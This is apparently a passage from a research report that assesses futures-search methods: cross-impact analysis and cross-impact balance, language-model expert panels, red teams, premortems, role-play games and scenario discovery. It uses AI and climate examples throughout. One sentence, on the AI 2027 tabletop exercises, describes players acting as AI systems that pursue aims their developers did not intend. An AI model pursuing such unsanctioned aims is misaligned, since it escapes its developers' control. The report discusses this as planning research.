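Gordon says one of the method's main benefits is what experts learn from resolving such contradictions. But the check can be useless for unlikely events. In an example about the chemical industry, a sixfold increase in the use of plastics has a probability of 0.15, and greater government intervention in innovation has a probability of 0.20. The probability of greater intervention, given the increase in plastics use, can then be anything from 0 to 1, so any estimate the experts give will pass the check. This is a serious gap in a search for neglected futures, many of which combine unlikely events.

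### How the random runs work

Later versions of the program work with odds, meaning the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In another of Gordon's examples, an event has a probability of 0.25 (odds of 0.33), which rises to 0.60 (odds of 1.5) if a second event occurs. Since 1.5 is 4.5 times 0.33, the program multiplies the first event's odds by 4.5 whenever the second occurs. The same multiplier applies even if other events have already changed the first event's probability, and that probability never exceeds 1, however many events raise it. For example, if other events had raised it to 0.50 (odds of 1), the second event would raise the odds to 4.5 and the probability to 0.82.

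A single run has four steps:

1. The program picks an undecided event at random.
2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the event happens if the number is below its current probability.
3. It multiplies the odds of the other events by one ratio if the event happened and by a different ratio if it did not.
4. It repeats these steps until it has decided every event.

Each run produces one scenario. After many runs, the share of runs in which an event occurred becomes its new probability. The analyst can then change an input, such as setting one event's probability to 1 to represent a policy, and compare the results.

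The random order can make the effects that experts state look smaller in the results. In the chemical example, the experts judged that if research moved to computers, the chance of declining returns on conventional research would fall from 0.20 to 0.05. When Gordon set the probability of that move to 1, the chance of declining returns fell only to 0.13, probably because in about half the runs the program decided on declining returns before the move could affect it. All eight results in Gordon's two tests are within about 0.01 of the midpoint between the initial chance and the experts' revised chance, which is 0.125 in this example, so they show only about half the stated effect. The 1968 program reduced this problem by deciding certain events first if they had to precede others.

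Someone looking for neglected futures would care more about the individual runs than the averages, but the runs mostly reproduce what the experts already think likely. If a combination has a 1 in 10,000 chance, about 90 per cent of batches of 1,000 runs will not include it. Murray Turoff's 1972 version used no random numbers. Every event with a probability of at least 50 per cent happened and the rest did not, so a future made up of several 40 per cent chances could never appear.

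### The objections of the 1970s

In an early objection to the 1968 formula, Selwyn Enzer pointed out that it barely allowed an unlikely event to become likely. One event could raise another's probability from 20 per cent to at most 36 per cent, so the program could not represent a breakthrough that made a remote possibility nearly certain. Enzer used ratios instead, which have no such ceiling. The 1968 program also left all other probabilities unchanged when an event did not happen, and the separate ratio for non-occurrence corrected that.

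It was harder to settle what the experts' answers meant. In the chemical example, growth in plastics raises the chance of government intervention from 0.20 to 0.30, because it increases demand for consumer protection and pollution control. Intervention lowers the chance of that growth from 0.15 to 0.10. Both judgements are within the limits and make sense as statements about cause and effect, but they contradict each other as conditional probabilities. The first implies that the chance of both events happening is 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, and the second implies that it is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. Jackson and Lawton observed that half the answers in such a table follow from the other half, so experts who supply all of them are likely to contradict themselves.

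Mitchell and Tydeman offered an explanation for the experts' answers. They reported that people often took the question to mean "if A happens first, how likely is B?" Plastics followed by regulation is a different future from regulation followed by plastics, so the two probabilities do not have to match. But the limits derived above do not apply to that question. An analyst can treat the numbers as ordinary conditional probabilities and check them against those limits, or treat them as the chances of one event following another and give up that check.

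Norman Dalkey objected that judgements about pairs do not determine the probability of a whole scenario. Suppose three events each have a probability of 0.5, and each pair has a probability of 0.25 of occurring together. The probability of all three occurring together could then be 0.25 or zero, and the judgements about pairs would be the same in either case.

Gordon concedes this point about pairs and raises other problems. Ten events need 90 conditional judgements and 40 events need 1,560, with a high chance of "falling asleep before completion". Nobody has proved that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than simple ones. Like morphological analysis, the method cannot reveal a missing parameter. Gordon's review mentions studies of Paris air traffic, Canadian softwood lumber and the European car industry, as well as a CIA study of Rhodesia's future. It does not compare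 any of their results with what happened later.

### Cross-impact balance

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle's cross-impact balance, published in 2006, avoids the argument about conditional probabilities by not using probabilities. Experts judge how strongly each value of a parameter promotes or hinders each value of the others, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. To test a combination, a computer takes each parameter in turn and totals the scores that each of its possible values receives from the other parameters' values in the combination. The combination is consistent if every parameter's chosen value scores at least as high as its alternatives.

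The following invented example has three parameters. The pace of AI progress is Fast or Slow, the lead belongs to One developer or Several, and rules are Strict or Light. Each number in the table is the support that the value on the left gives to Fast, One or Strict. The opposite value (Slow, Several or Light) gets the same number with its sign reversed.

| If this holds | Support for Fast | Support for One | Support for Strict |
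|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | – | 0 | +1 |
| Slow | – | −1 | −1 |
| One | −1 | – | +2 |
| Several | +2 | – | −1 |
| Strict | −2 | +1 | – |
| Light | +1 | −1 | – |

In the combination Fast–Several–Light, Fast gets +2 from Several and +1 from Light. The total of +3 favours Fast, so the pace passes. One gets 0 from Fast and −1 from Light, and the total of −1 favours Several, so the lead passes too. Strict gets +1 from Fast and −1 from Several, which is a tie, so Light can stay. The next table shows this check for all eight combinations. A positive total favours Fast, One or Strict, and a negative total favours the opposite value.

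| Combination | Total for Fast | Total for One | Total for Strict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast–One–Strict | −3 | +1 | +3 | Fails on pace |
| Fast–One–Light | 0 | −1 | +3 | Fails on lead and rules |
| Fast–Several–Strict | 0 | +1 | 0 | Fails on lead |
| Fast–Several–Light | +3 | −1 | 0 | Consistent |
| Slow–One–Strict | −3 | 0 | +1 | Consistent |
| Slow–One–Light | 0 | −2 | +1 | Fails on lead and rules |
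| Slow–Several–Strict | 0 | 0 | −2 | Fails on rules |
| Slow–Several–Light | +3 | −2 | −2 | Fails on pace |

No pair of values in this example is impossible, so a cross-consistency assessment would keep all eight combinations, while CIB keeps two. CIB also allows one influence to offset another. In Fast–Several–Strict, strict rules hold progress back by 2 and competition drives it forward by 2, so the fast pace passes. The combination still fails because strict rules favour a single leader.

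Because CIB adds up scores, three weak influences of +1 exactly cancel one strong influence of −3, whether or not they would in reality. Each score also covers a pair of conditions, so CIB cannot represent an effect that appears only when three conditions occur together.

### What a single score can change

Suppose one judge thinks that fast progress would create more pressure for regulation, and raises the effect of Fast on Strict from +1 to +2. In Fast–Several–Light, the total for Strict rises from 0 to +1, so Strict beats Light and the combination fails. Changing one of twelve scores by one point has removed half of the surviving futures, including the only one with fast progress. Slow–One–Strict also depends on a tie, so a one-point change elsewhere could remove it too.

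Analysts can relax the test by accepting combinations that fail by no more than a set amount, measured as the largest gap between a chosen value's total and that of a better alternative. After the change, Fast–Several–Light fails by 2 points (+1 for Strict against −1 for Light). An analyst who tolerates gaps of 2 would readmit it and also admit Fast–Several–Strict. The method does not determine the right tolerance, so someone has to choose how many futures to keep.

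CIB also removes temporary states. If every parameter in the altered example moves to its best-supported value at each step, Fast–Several–Light first becomes Fast–Several–Strict, as governments respond to rapid progress. It then becomes Fast–One–Strict, because strict rules favour a single leader. Finally, progress slows under one developer and strict rules, which gives Slow–One–Strict. The standard test keeps only this last combination. Yet each of the three earlier states could last for years, and a government might need a plan for one of them far more than for the final one.

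An inconsistent combination may therefore be impossible, or it may describe a world in transition. Before discarding it, an analyst can use the scores to trace which combination would come next and ask how long the transition might last.

### The audit of the UN climate scenarios

The best evidence that CIB can expose a neglected future comes from climate research. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* in 2000, and climate researchers used its scenarios widely. The scenarios fall into four families, each with its own storyline about how the world develops. The A1 family has separate groups for energy systems that rely heavily on fossil fuels, rely on other sources, or balance the two. The modelling teams considered similar variations for the other families, but the IPCC did not put those variations in separate groups.

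*Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (Schweizer and Kriegler, 2012) scored these storylines with CIB and compared them with other combinations of the same elements. The four storylines varied widely in internal consistency. The panel's set also underrepresented futures with highly carbon-intensive development.

This finding grew out of Vanessa Schweizer's doctoral work. Schweizer reports in *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* that highly carbon-intensive futures scored as perfectly consistent, including some whose emissions might exceed any that the panel had discussed. They remained consistent when Schweizer changed the judgements, so a one-point disagreement like the one above would probably not have removed them. The consistency of the non-fossil futures in the A1 family depended more on the judgements, and it improved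 substantially when Schweizer strengthened the assumed influence of global environmental policy.

The panel had considered fossil fuels, since a whole group of A1 scenarios depended on them. Energy was already one of the parameters, and the gap was that few scenarios combined heavy fossil use with other kinds of society. In the terms used earlier, this looks more like a discarded candidate than a missing parameter.

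The audit's finding agreed with evidence on emissions, but that evidence was published first, so it is less clear than it first seems whether later emissions confirmed the finding. Schweizer writes that the study "anticipated" observations that global emissions were tracking the highest rates the panel had considered. But the papers reporting those observations appeared between 2006 and 2008, and Schweizer completed the doctorate in May 2010. *The new global growth path* (Sheehan, 2008) had also described a shift to rapid, coal-heavy growth, led by developing countries, and contrasted it with the panel's main scenarios.

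Emissions after 2010 give the audit mixed support. Sheehan expected that, without policies beyond those of 2006, carbon dioxide emissions from burning fuel would nearly double between 2000 and 2020. They rose by a little under half between 2000 and 2019, and growth slowed during the 2010s. The world had a decade of carbon-intensive growth, but the most extreme version did not follow. That does not refute the audit, because CIB measures how well the parts of a future support one another, and even a perfectly consistent future may never happen.

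The audit found a specific gap in an influential set of scenarios, using judgements that other researchers could change and test. It is limited as evidence for CIB mainly because coal use was already surging at the time, and a researcher who knew this could have reached the same conclusion without a matrix.

Others have since recommended or repeated this kind of audit. Kemp-Benedict, in *Telling better stories*, concludes that CIB should help with the next round of climate scenarios, and should help more if combined with techniques that ensure the scenarios are diverse. Song, Zhang and Lu, in *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency of Energy Transition*, test the internal consistency of scenarios in which countries become carbon neutral.

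### One and a half million climate futures

Researchers used CIB on a much larger scale when preparing the next set of climate scenarios, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. The pathways' designers wanted five types of future, distinguished by how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to climate change. The CIB study looked for combinations of social and economic trends that would produce each type.

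The researchers first asked 74 experts which factors mattered most, and 25 replied in time. Their answers led to a list of 13 factors, including population, income, extreme poverty, carbon intensity and quality of governance. Each could follow a low, medium or high trend, which gives 3¹³ = 1,594,323 combinations. Scoring the full set of influences between factors required 1,404 scores. Experts at a workshop could provide 108 in an hour or less, so one person at that pace would need about 13 hours. The researchers instead divided the work among 19 experts according to their fields. Several factors had more than one judge, so the team could form two panels, A and B, and compare their results.

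The worst combinations had inconsistency scores of 93 or more. The team kept the 1,000 most consistent combinations, about 0.06 per cent of the total, with scores from 0 to 9. All five types of future appeared among them, but in panel A's results, 850 of the 1,000 belonged to the three types in which cutting emissions and adapting are both easy, both moderately hard or both very hard.

That figure has two possible explanations. Good government, education and wealth may really tend to rise and fall together. But a method that rewards mutual support will also tend to favour worlds in which many things go well or badly at once, and planners may overlook the mixed futures that it ranks lower. Comparing the share of mixed futures among the 850 with their share among all 1.6 million combinations would help to separate the two explanations.

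Panel A's scores also allowed one of the less common types, a more surprising world with strong innovation and clean energy but poor government, in which technology reduces emissions while gains in education and income remain modest. The scores suggested what kind of society this might be, but CIB did not discover the general type, because the designers had already reserved a place for it. The two panels agreed that poor governance marks the futures in which adapting is hardest. They disagreed about the role of innovation, so that finding depended on which experts the team had asked.

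The team also had to decide which factors made adaptation or emission cuts harder and how much weight to give each one. Different choices moved futures from one type to another, and giving some factors more weight could produce more of the mixed futures. The computer checked every combination, but people decided what the results meant and how far down the ranked list to read.

### Language models as judges

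Collecting hundreds or thousands of scores is slow and expensive, so researchers have started using language models to supply them. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) used a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for an entire CIB exercise on Germany's energy transition between 2025 and 2050.

The model played five experts, in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs, who had to argue, record dissent and then agree on one answer. The simulated panel chose 15 parameters with three values each, which allow about 14.3 million combinations and need 1,890 scores. It rated its confidence in every score from 1 to 5. The researchers then varied the scores at random, by more where confidence was low and in later years. They added further random disturbances and ran the model of Germany's future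 10,000 times in five-year steps.

Over the simulated decades, a growing share of the runs moved towards net-zero emissions. A second simulated panel, with ten personas representing groups such as industry, households and trade unions, compared four pathways and chose one in which the country reaches net zero with a limited role for hydrogen and climate policy becomes strict only in 2045. A third panel turned the result into numbers for energy models.

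The procedure has several advantages for a search. Ross and Ross estimate that it takes days instead of months, and they kept more than 250,000 words of simulated discussion, so a critic can look up the reason for any score. Running it again with different experts or assumptions takes little extra work. Randomly varying the scores also addresses the fragility of standard CIB, because an analyst can see whether a future still appears under many slightly different sets of judgements. Because the program follows each run through time, it can keep states that would fail a test for long-run stability.

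But the experiment shows only that the procedure runs, since it had no human panel for comparison. The five experts all came from one model, so their disagreements may cover a much narrower range than those of five people. If the model has absorbed a common assumption about energy policy, all five may share it, and looking for low confidence ratings will not catch a mistake that the model rates with high confidence. Ross and Ross suggest using several models as the experts, which would reduce this problem, though models trained on similar text might still share many assumptions.

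The later steps also filtered out some futures that a search for neglected scenarios should keep. Before the second panel compared pathways, a screening step excluded those that slid back after improving, changed in a late rush, or made large jumps without a credible story. The panel then had instructions to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050 and to justify any exception. Those choices suit a study meant to supply an energy model with one usable pathway. In a broader search, they would repeat the neglect of discontinuities that van Notten found in ordinary scenario work. Ross and Ross also acknowledge that their random disturbances do not represent a real break in how the system works, because the method still assumes that the system settles into a stable pattern.

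Researchers could already run a better test of language models. The climate researchers have scores from two human panels for the same 13 factors. A model could fill in the same matrix, and researchers could check whether its scores differed from the panels' by more than the panels differed from each other. They could also compare the lists of surviving futures, because a few small differences in the scores can change those lists a great deal. The test would need some new factors, because the published climate work may be in a model's training data.

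### Cross-impact scores for AI futures

The studies above apply cross-impact balance to climate and energy, and Ross and Ross used AI as a judge, not as a subject. Neither the Centre for Future Generations nor Kilian and colleagues, whose searches of AI futures were the two most explicit described earlier, scored how developments influence one another.

The centre's nine yes/no parameters would be a practical starting point for a cross-impact study. Experts would have to give 9 × 8 × 4 = 288 scores, which would take less than three hours at the climate experts' pace. A cross-consistency assessment would need half as many, because it judges each pair once rather than in both directions. Scoring both directions allows for effects of different strengths. For example, an arms race between governments may speed up automated AI research more or less than automated research intensifies the arms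 race.

Scores would also soften the centre's rule that US–China rivalry cannot escalate without automated AI research. In CIB, the absence of automated research could count 2 points against escalating rivalry, while economically useful agents and a narrow American lead could each count 1 or 2 points in its favour. Escalating rivalry could then be consistent with the other factors in some of the 128 combinations that the rule deleted, but not in others. Critics could change a score they disputed and see which combinations were restored.

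CIB favours conditions that can sustain themselves, but AI scenarios often look only five or ten years ahead, and much of a period that short may be transitional. A study of AI futures would therefore need to report the unstable combinations along the way, with an estimate of how long each might last, as well as the few stable ones.

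## Do red teams, premortems and role-play games find futures that planners missed?

Red teams, premortems and role-play games start with a plan or the future a group already expects, rather than with a list of parameters as morphological analysis and the cross-impact methods do. Participants then look for ways that plan or future could go wrong. A red team plays the opponent. In a premortem, planners assume that their plan has failed and explain why. In a role-play game, players with conflicting aims respond to one another, and their decisions determine what happens.

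### Taking the opponent's part

Armed forces have long used red teams to test their plans. (AI companies use the same term for people who try to make a model misbehave.) A typical exercise against a plan has five steps:

1. The planners hand over the plan and write down the assumptions it depends on.
2. People who did not write the plan take on the opponent's aims, resources and limits.
3. They look for the assumptions that the opponent could most cheaply make false.
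4. They make moves against the plan, the planners respond, and a referee decides what happens.
5. The planners revise the plan, and the red team may attack it again.

A busy team might skip the fourth step and just write a memo on what the opponent would do. Green and Armstrong tested a similar shortcut in *Role Thinking* (2011). They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year university students to predict decisions in nine real conflicts. Participants were told to think through how each party would see the situation. The naval students were right 31 per cent of the time and the others 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. When groups of students acted out the same conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones 60 per cent of the time.

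The result suggests that imagining an opponent's view adds little unless someone on the other side can respond, though a professional red team may know its opponent far better than these students knew the parties.

### The premortem and the 30 per cent claim

Gary Klein, an American psychologist, introduced many managers to the premortem in a 2007 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. Jason Collins, in *The premortem*, sets out Klein's procedure:

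1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly.
3. Each member writes down, alone, every possible reason for the failure, including reasons they would normally keep quiet out of politeness or office politics.
4. Members read out one reason each in turn, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all.
5. The project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

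In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing algorithms for military air campaign planners. During the premortem, someone who had been silent said that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would help, but they had been reluctant to mention it. The exercise brought out what people knew but had kept to themselves, which is easier than finding a future that none of them has thought of.

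Klein cited one piece of research, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. As Collins points out, people in that research who treated an event as certain gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons, so the extra ones could all be worthless. Klein wrongly reported that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes.

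*Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, an article on helping clinic patients stop smoking, exaggerates the claim further by crediting the 1989 research with a 30 per cent gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes.

### Later trials of the premortem

Most later trials measured confidence. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did, or listing only cons. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar effect among 53 students who assessed a university's response to a security breach. In a second experiment, with 43 students, they found no significant difference between doing the premortem alone and in a group, though a sample that small could easily miss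 one. Lower confidence is welcome if planners are overconfident, but it does not show that they have found anything new.

Gallop and Bischoff came closer to measuring discovery in 2016. They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, randomly divided them into teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find risks in the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had only a contact fuse. Senior academics scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique had produced them.

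The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both measures. They were also better at identifying the potentially catastrophic risks that planners had missed in the historical case behind the exercise. This was in effect a retrospective test, and it is the best evidence that premortems can find neglected futures. But it covers only one engineering plan, and the team sizes imply at most 25 teams.

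Studies agree less on whether premortems change what people do. Army cadets who used one before timed field exercises committed fewer fouls than with the standard military review, and took no longer. But in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), where 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams, the premortem reduced overconfidence without making participants more likely to act to improve their results. They also blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather.

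Blaming outside causes is less of a problem in a search for scenarios, because planners want to hear about shocks they cannot control. But it could skew the list. A ministry that imagines its AI policy failing might describe many futures in which a rival state cheats and few in which its own advice was wrong.

Users of premortems are more enthusiastic than the trials alone would justify. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and judged them highly effective at drawing out risks. The review covers far more practical experience than any of the experiments, but EFCOG recommends the technique as good practice.

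### Acting out a conflict

The strongest numbers in this field come from Kesten Green, a New Zealand forecasting researcher. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of predicting the decisions in six real conflicts. One was role-play, which went as follows:

1. Each player reads a description of one role and keeps to that role throughout.
2. The players read an account of the conflict that stops before the decision.
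3. They form groups with one player for each role.
4. The parties hold meetings and private discussions, usually for an hour or less, and may improvise if they stay in character and true to the account.
5. When the group reaches a decision or runs out of time, the players match the result to one of the options on a printed list.

Green gave the same material to other participants, who used their own judgement, and to experts in game theory, the mathematical study of how people choose when the result depends on what others choose. The role-players, mostly students, matched the real decision 64 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the game theorists and 28 per cent for those using their own judgement.

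Some commentators suggested that other kinds of conflict might suit game theorists better. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore added three conflicts of types that game theorists had chosen to study, and combined them with the five earlier conflicts in which the parties had dealt with each other. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

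| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers' dispute over an investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| American football players' share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Employee's grievance over pay | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
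| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did better than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. Green had asked 77 academics, students, conflict managers and others beforehand, and their median guesses were 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for novice role-players. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) argued that biases in the design of the first study had favoured game theory, so the real advantage of role-play was probably larger. But Armstrong was not a neutral judge, because the role-play results for four of the first six conflicts came from Armstrong's own earlier research.

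The artists' protest is the most relevant case for finding neglected futures. The judges and game theorists underweighted the real outcome. Only about one in twenty picked it, which is worse than guessing. Four of the 14 role-playing groups arrived at it. At that rate, one run of the game would probably have missed it, but five independent runs would have had about an 81 per cent chance of producing it at least once.

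Green combined the runs for each conflict and got the right answer in seven of the eight. Combining them makes sense for a forecaster, who needs one answer, but someone searching for scenarios should keep the results that only one or two groups reached.

These experiments could not detect a completely unexpected decision, because the players had to match their result to a list of three to six options. They are good evidence that role-play brings out underweighted outcomes, but no evidence that it finds missing parameters. The parties were also known and a decision was near, whereas the designer of a game about AI in 2035 has to guess who the important parties will be.

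### Warnings that decision-makers set aside

Planners may not prepare for a future even after an exercise finds it. In *Role Playing*, Armstrong (2001) retells the journalist David Halberstam's account of an exercise in which high-ranking American officers acted out a plan to bomb North Vietnam. In the exercise, limited bombing failed to achieve the military's aims. Unlimited bombing had some military advantages, but not bombing at all came out best overall. The president and his advisers chose limited bombing, and it failed.

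The exercise correctly warned the government about its preferred plan, but the government went ahead anyway. Nobody can check whether not bombing would have worked better, and the account does not show that the officers saw a danger other advisers had missed.

In 1999 the New Zealand government split up its remaining electricity generator, and executives at a competitor, Contact Energy, role-played how the companies in the new market would behave. The executives ignored the result because the players' behaviour was so far from what they believed companies should and would do. A Contact Energy manager later told Green that the role-play "had already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

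The executives rejected the test because it contradicted the expectations it was meant to check. A search is meant to produce surprising results, but these are also the easiest to dismiss as flaws in the game.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used premortems in the US government, warn that news of a premortem may leak and reduce support for the strategy being tested. Participants may also use the exercise to weaken or delay a plan. Miller and Rosenblum therefore held premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. This may have made participants franker, but without a record nobody can compare the failures they imagined with what later happened.

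### What players have added in AI games

*Intelligence Rising*, a role-play game about competition to develop advanced AI, grew out of *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a review of ways to explore the future of AI. Avin found weaknesses in most of these methods. Fiction has to entertain, predictions by specialists in one discipline tend to be poor, and surveys of experts record what people think but not why. Avin considered participatory exercises such as role-play perhaps the most promising, provided they were realistic and drew on data and many disciplines.

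In the game, teams represent countries such as the United States and China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The teams choose what to do, and a moderator works out the consequences. *Beyond human control* (2025), a press feature, describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator had announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan was now more likely.

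The players introduced the total export ban, but the moderator connected it to Taiwan. In any refereed game, part of the story depends on the referee's beliefs about the world. Identifying what the players discovered therefore requires a record of who introduced each event.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew general lessons from facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. They report that AI races were destabilising, and that players often made international agreements, which then came under strain. They also report that cybersecurity mattered a great deal and that unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

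The agreements are more informative, because players reached them despite strong incentives to compete. The finding that races are unstable is weaker evidence, because the designers built the game around a race. The lessons also rely on the judgement of the people who ran the sessions, who may better remember the games that fitted their expectations.

The AI Futures Project used about 25 tabletop exercises in preparing *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. Participants played governments, companies and, less commonly, the AI systems themselves. Someone playing an AI can pursue aims that its developers did not intend, which might never come up in a game between countries and companies. But the finished scenario also draws on the writers' own forecasts and comments from outside experts, so readers cannot tell how many of its events came from the games.

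RAND runs the largest set of AI crisis games. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a game, that is about 13 players per game. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* has since put the number of runs in the hundreds. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

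*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a role-play format in which the designers write an acute crisis that is also a sign of where AI may be heading. Participants act as the senior committee that advises the US president on national security, discuss what the crisis means, and recommend a response.

In two role-play games, the players' main contribution was a list of things the government lacked. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which covers a game about biological threats, lists better disease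 surveillance, closer monitoring of proliferation, and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence. A government could use either list, but each addresses a future that the game's designers had already written.

The same applies to three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers facing criminals who were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. The organisers based the exercises on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, so the officials were practising for a danger that experts had already described.

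### What attacks on a plan tend to miss

Players can surprise a game's designers only within the setting and roles the designers give them. If the teams represent Washington, Beijing and the largest AI companies, the game will be about what those teams do. No team will play volunteers who improve a freely available model until it rivals the companies' products. A moderator could add that future, but would have to think of it first. RAND's format also narrows the search, because a committee on national security will look for problems it can handle.

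Slow change is also hard to find by looking for attacks or crises. Suppose that over ten years the staff of a ministry come to rely on AI advice until none of them can tell when it is wrong. A red team would have no opponent to play. In a two-hour crisis game, the change would be too gradual to appear in any single turn. A premortem could find it if the leader asked why the staff could no longer recognise bad advice by 2036, but the leader would then have supplied the future the exercise was supposed to find. This weakness follows from how the exercises work, and the trials described above did not measure how serious it is.

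RAND has run its games 52 times, which answers the objection that a single game proves little, but those runs covered nine scenarios, so each was played fewer than six times on average. Six runs of Green's artists' protest would still have missed the real decision about 13 per cent of the time, even though players reached it in more than a quarter of the games. If players reach an outcome once in fifty games, it would take about 114 runs to have a 90 per cent chance of seeing it. Few organisations could gather people that often, which is one reason to let computers search for failures instead.

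The people who run these games would say that finding neglected futures is only part of the games' purpose. Avin accepts that no tool can reliably predict the future of AI, but argues that such exercises widen the range of futures people consider and give people a common language for discussing them. Girven presents RAND's games as a way to test whether institutions can learn faster than the technologies they build. An official who has practised for a familiar crisis may handle the real one better, even if the game contained no new ideas. This is a reasonable defence of the games as training, but it doesn't show that the events in them are futures planners have neglected.

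Designers could collect that evidence with little extra work. Before a game, they would make a dated list of every course of events they expected and give it to someone outside the team. Several groups would then play from the same starting point, while a note-taker recorded whether a player or the moderator introduced each event. Afterwards, people who had not seen the games could count the plausible events that were missing from the list. Government groups that fear leaks might refuse to keep such a record, but universities and research institutes could do it with the games they already run.

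## Can computers search for futures that nobody proposed?

A computer can produce thousands of scenarios in the afternoon a group may need to role-play one. In scenario discovery, researchers run a simulation under many different assumptions and look for what the failures have in common. In planning search, a program links permitted events into sequences and reports every outcome they can reach. Language models write scenarios directly as text.

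Any of these methods can find a combination that nobody suggested, but people still supply the elements, because they write the simulation, the list of events, or the text a language model trains on.

### Running a plan until it fails

Scenario discovery belongs to robust decision making, an approach that looks for policies that work acceptably in many futures instead of best in the likeliest one. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, describes it as using algorithms to find the plausible conditions that may lead to unacceptable results, so that planners can hedge against them. Like a premortem, it starts with a plan and looks for ways the plan could fail. Lempert (2020), who helped develop the method at RAND, outlines a procedure that comes to five steps:

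1. Analysts choose a plan, define failure, and give each uncertain factor a range of values.
2. They run a model many times, with different values from those ranges each time.
3. They mark each run as a success or a failure.
4. An algorithm looks for a few simple conditions that hold in most of the failures and few of the successes.
5. The analysts present those conditions as a scenario.

Suppose a ministry plans to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI, and the plan fails if more than 100,000 people are ever waiting for a course. The ministry runs a model 1,000 times, varying ten factors, and the plan fails in 100 runs. The algorithm finds that failures cluster where companies adopt AI quickly and the number of teachers grows slowly. Analysts call such a region a box because it sets limits on each factor. The plan fails in 84 of the 120 runs in this box.

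Coverage is the share of all failures that are inside the box, here 84 out of 100. Density is the share of runs inside the box that fail, here 84 out of 120, or 70 per cent. Since the plan failed in 10 per cent of all runs, failure is seven times as common in the box as overall. A further measure, interpretability, depends mainly on how few conditions define the box, because readers can remember two conditions much more easily than eight.

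Improving one measure usually worsens another. A stricter limit on the speed of adoption might shrink the box to 60 runs with 57 failures, which raises density to 95 per cent but cuts coverage to 57 per cent. The algorithm therefore produces many boxes, and the user picks one. The EMA Workbench software guide *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats an analysis that Bryant and Lempert published in 2010, in which 89 of the 882 runs were cases of interest. One box had 100 per cent density but only 51 per cent coverage, so about 44 of the 89 cases lay outside it.

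The failures outside the box may be the most useful ones in a search for neglected futures. In the ministry's example, the plan failed for some other reason in 16 of the 880 runs outside the box, and a report built around the box would leave these failures out. Analysts can remove the runs inside the box and search the rest for a second box, but with only 16 failures the algorithm could easily find a pattern that is due to chance.

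The usual algorithm, PRIM (the patient rule induction method), starts with the full range of every factor and repeatedly trims a thin slice from whichever edge leaves the highest share of failures. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018), a set of conference slides, warns that PRIM tends to overfit by adding conditions that reflect chance features of the sample. Bryant and Lempert proposed a check for this. Suppose that without the condition on teachers, the ministry's box would hold 150 runs, 90 of them failures (60 per cent). If the condition made no difference, 120 runs would include 84 or more failures less than 2 per cent of the time, so the analysts would keep the condition.

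### Scenarios for the Colorado River

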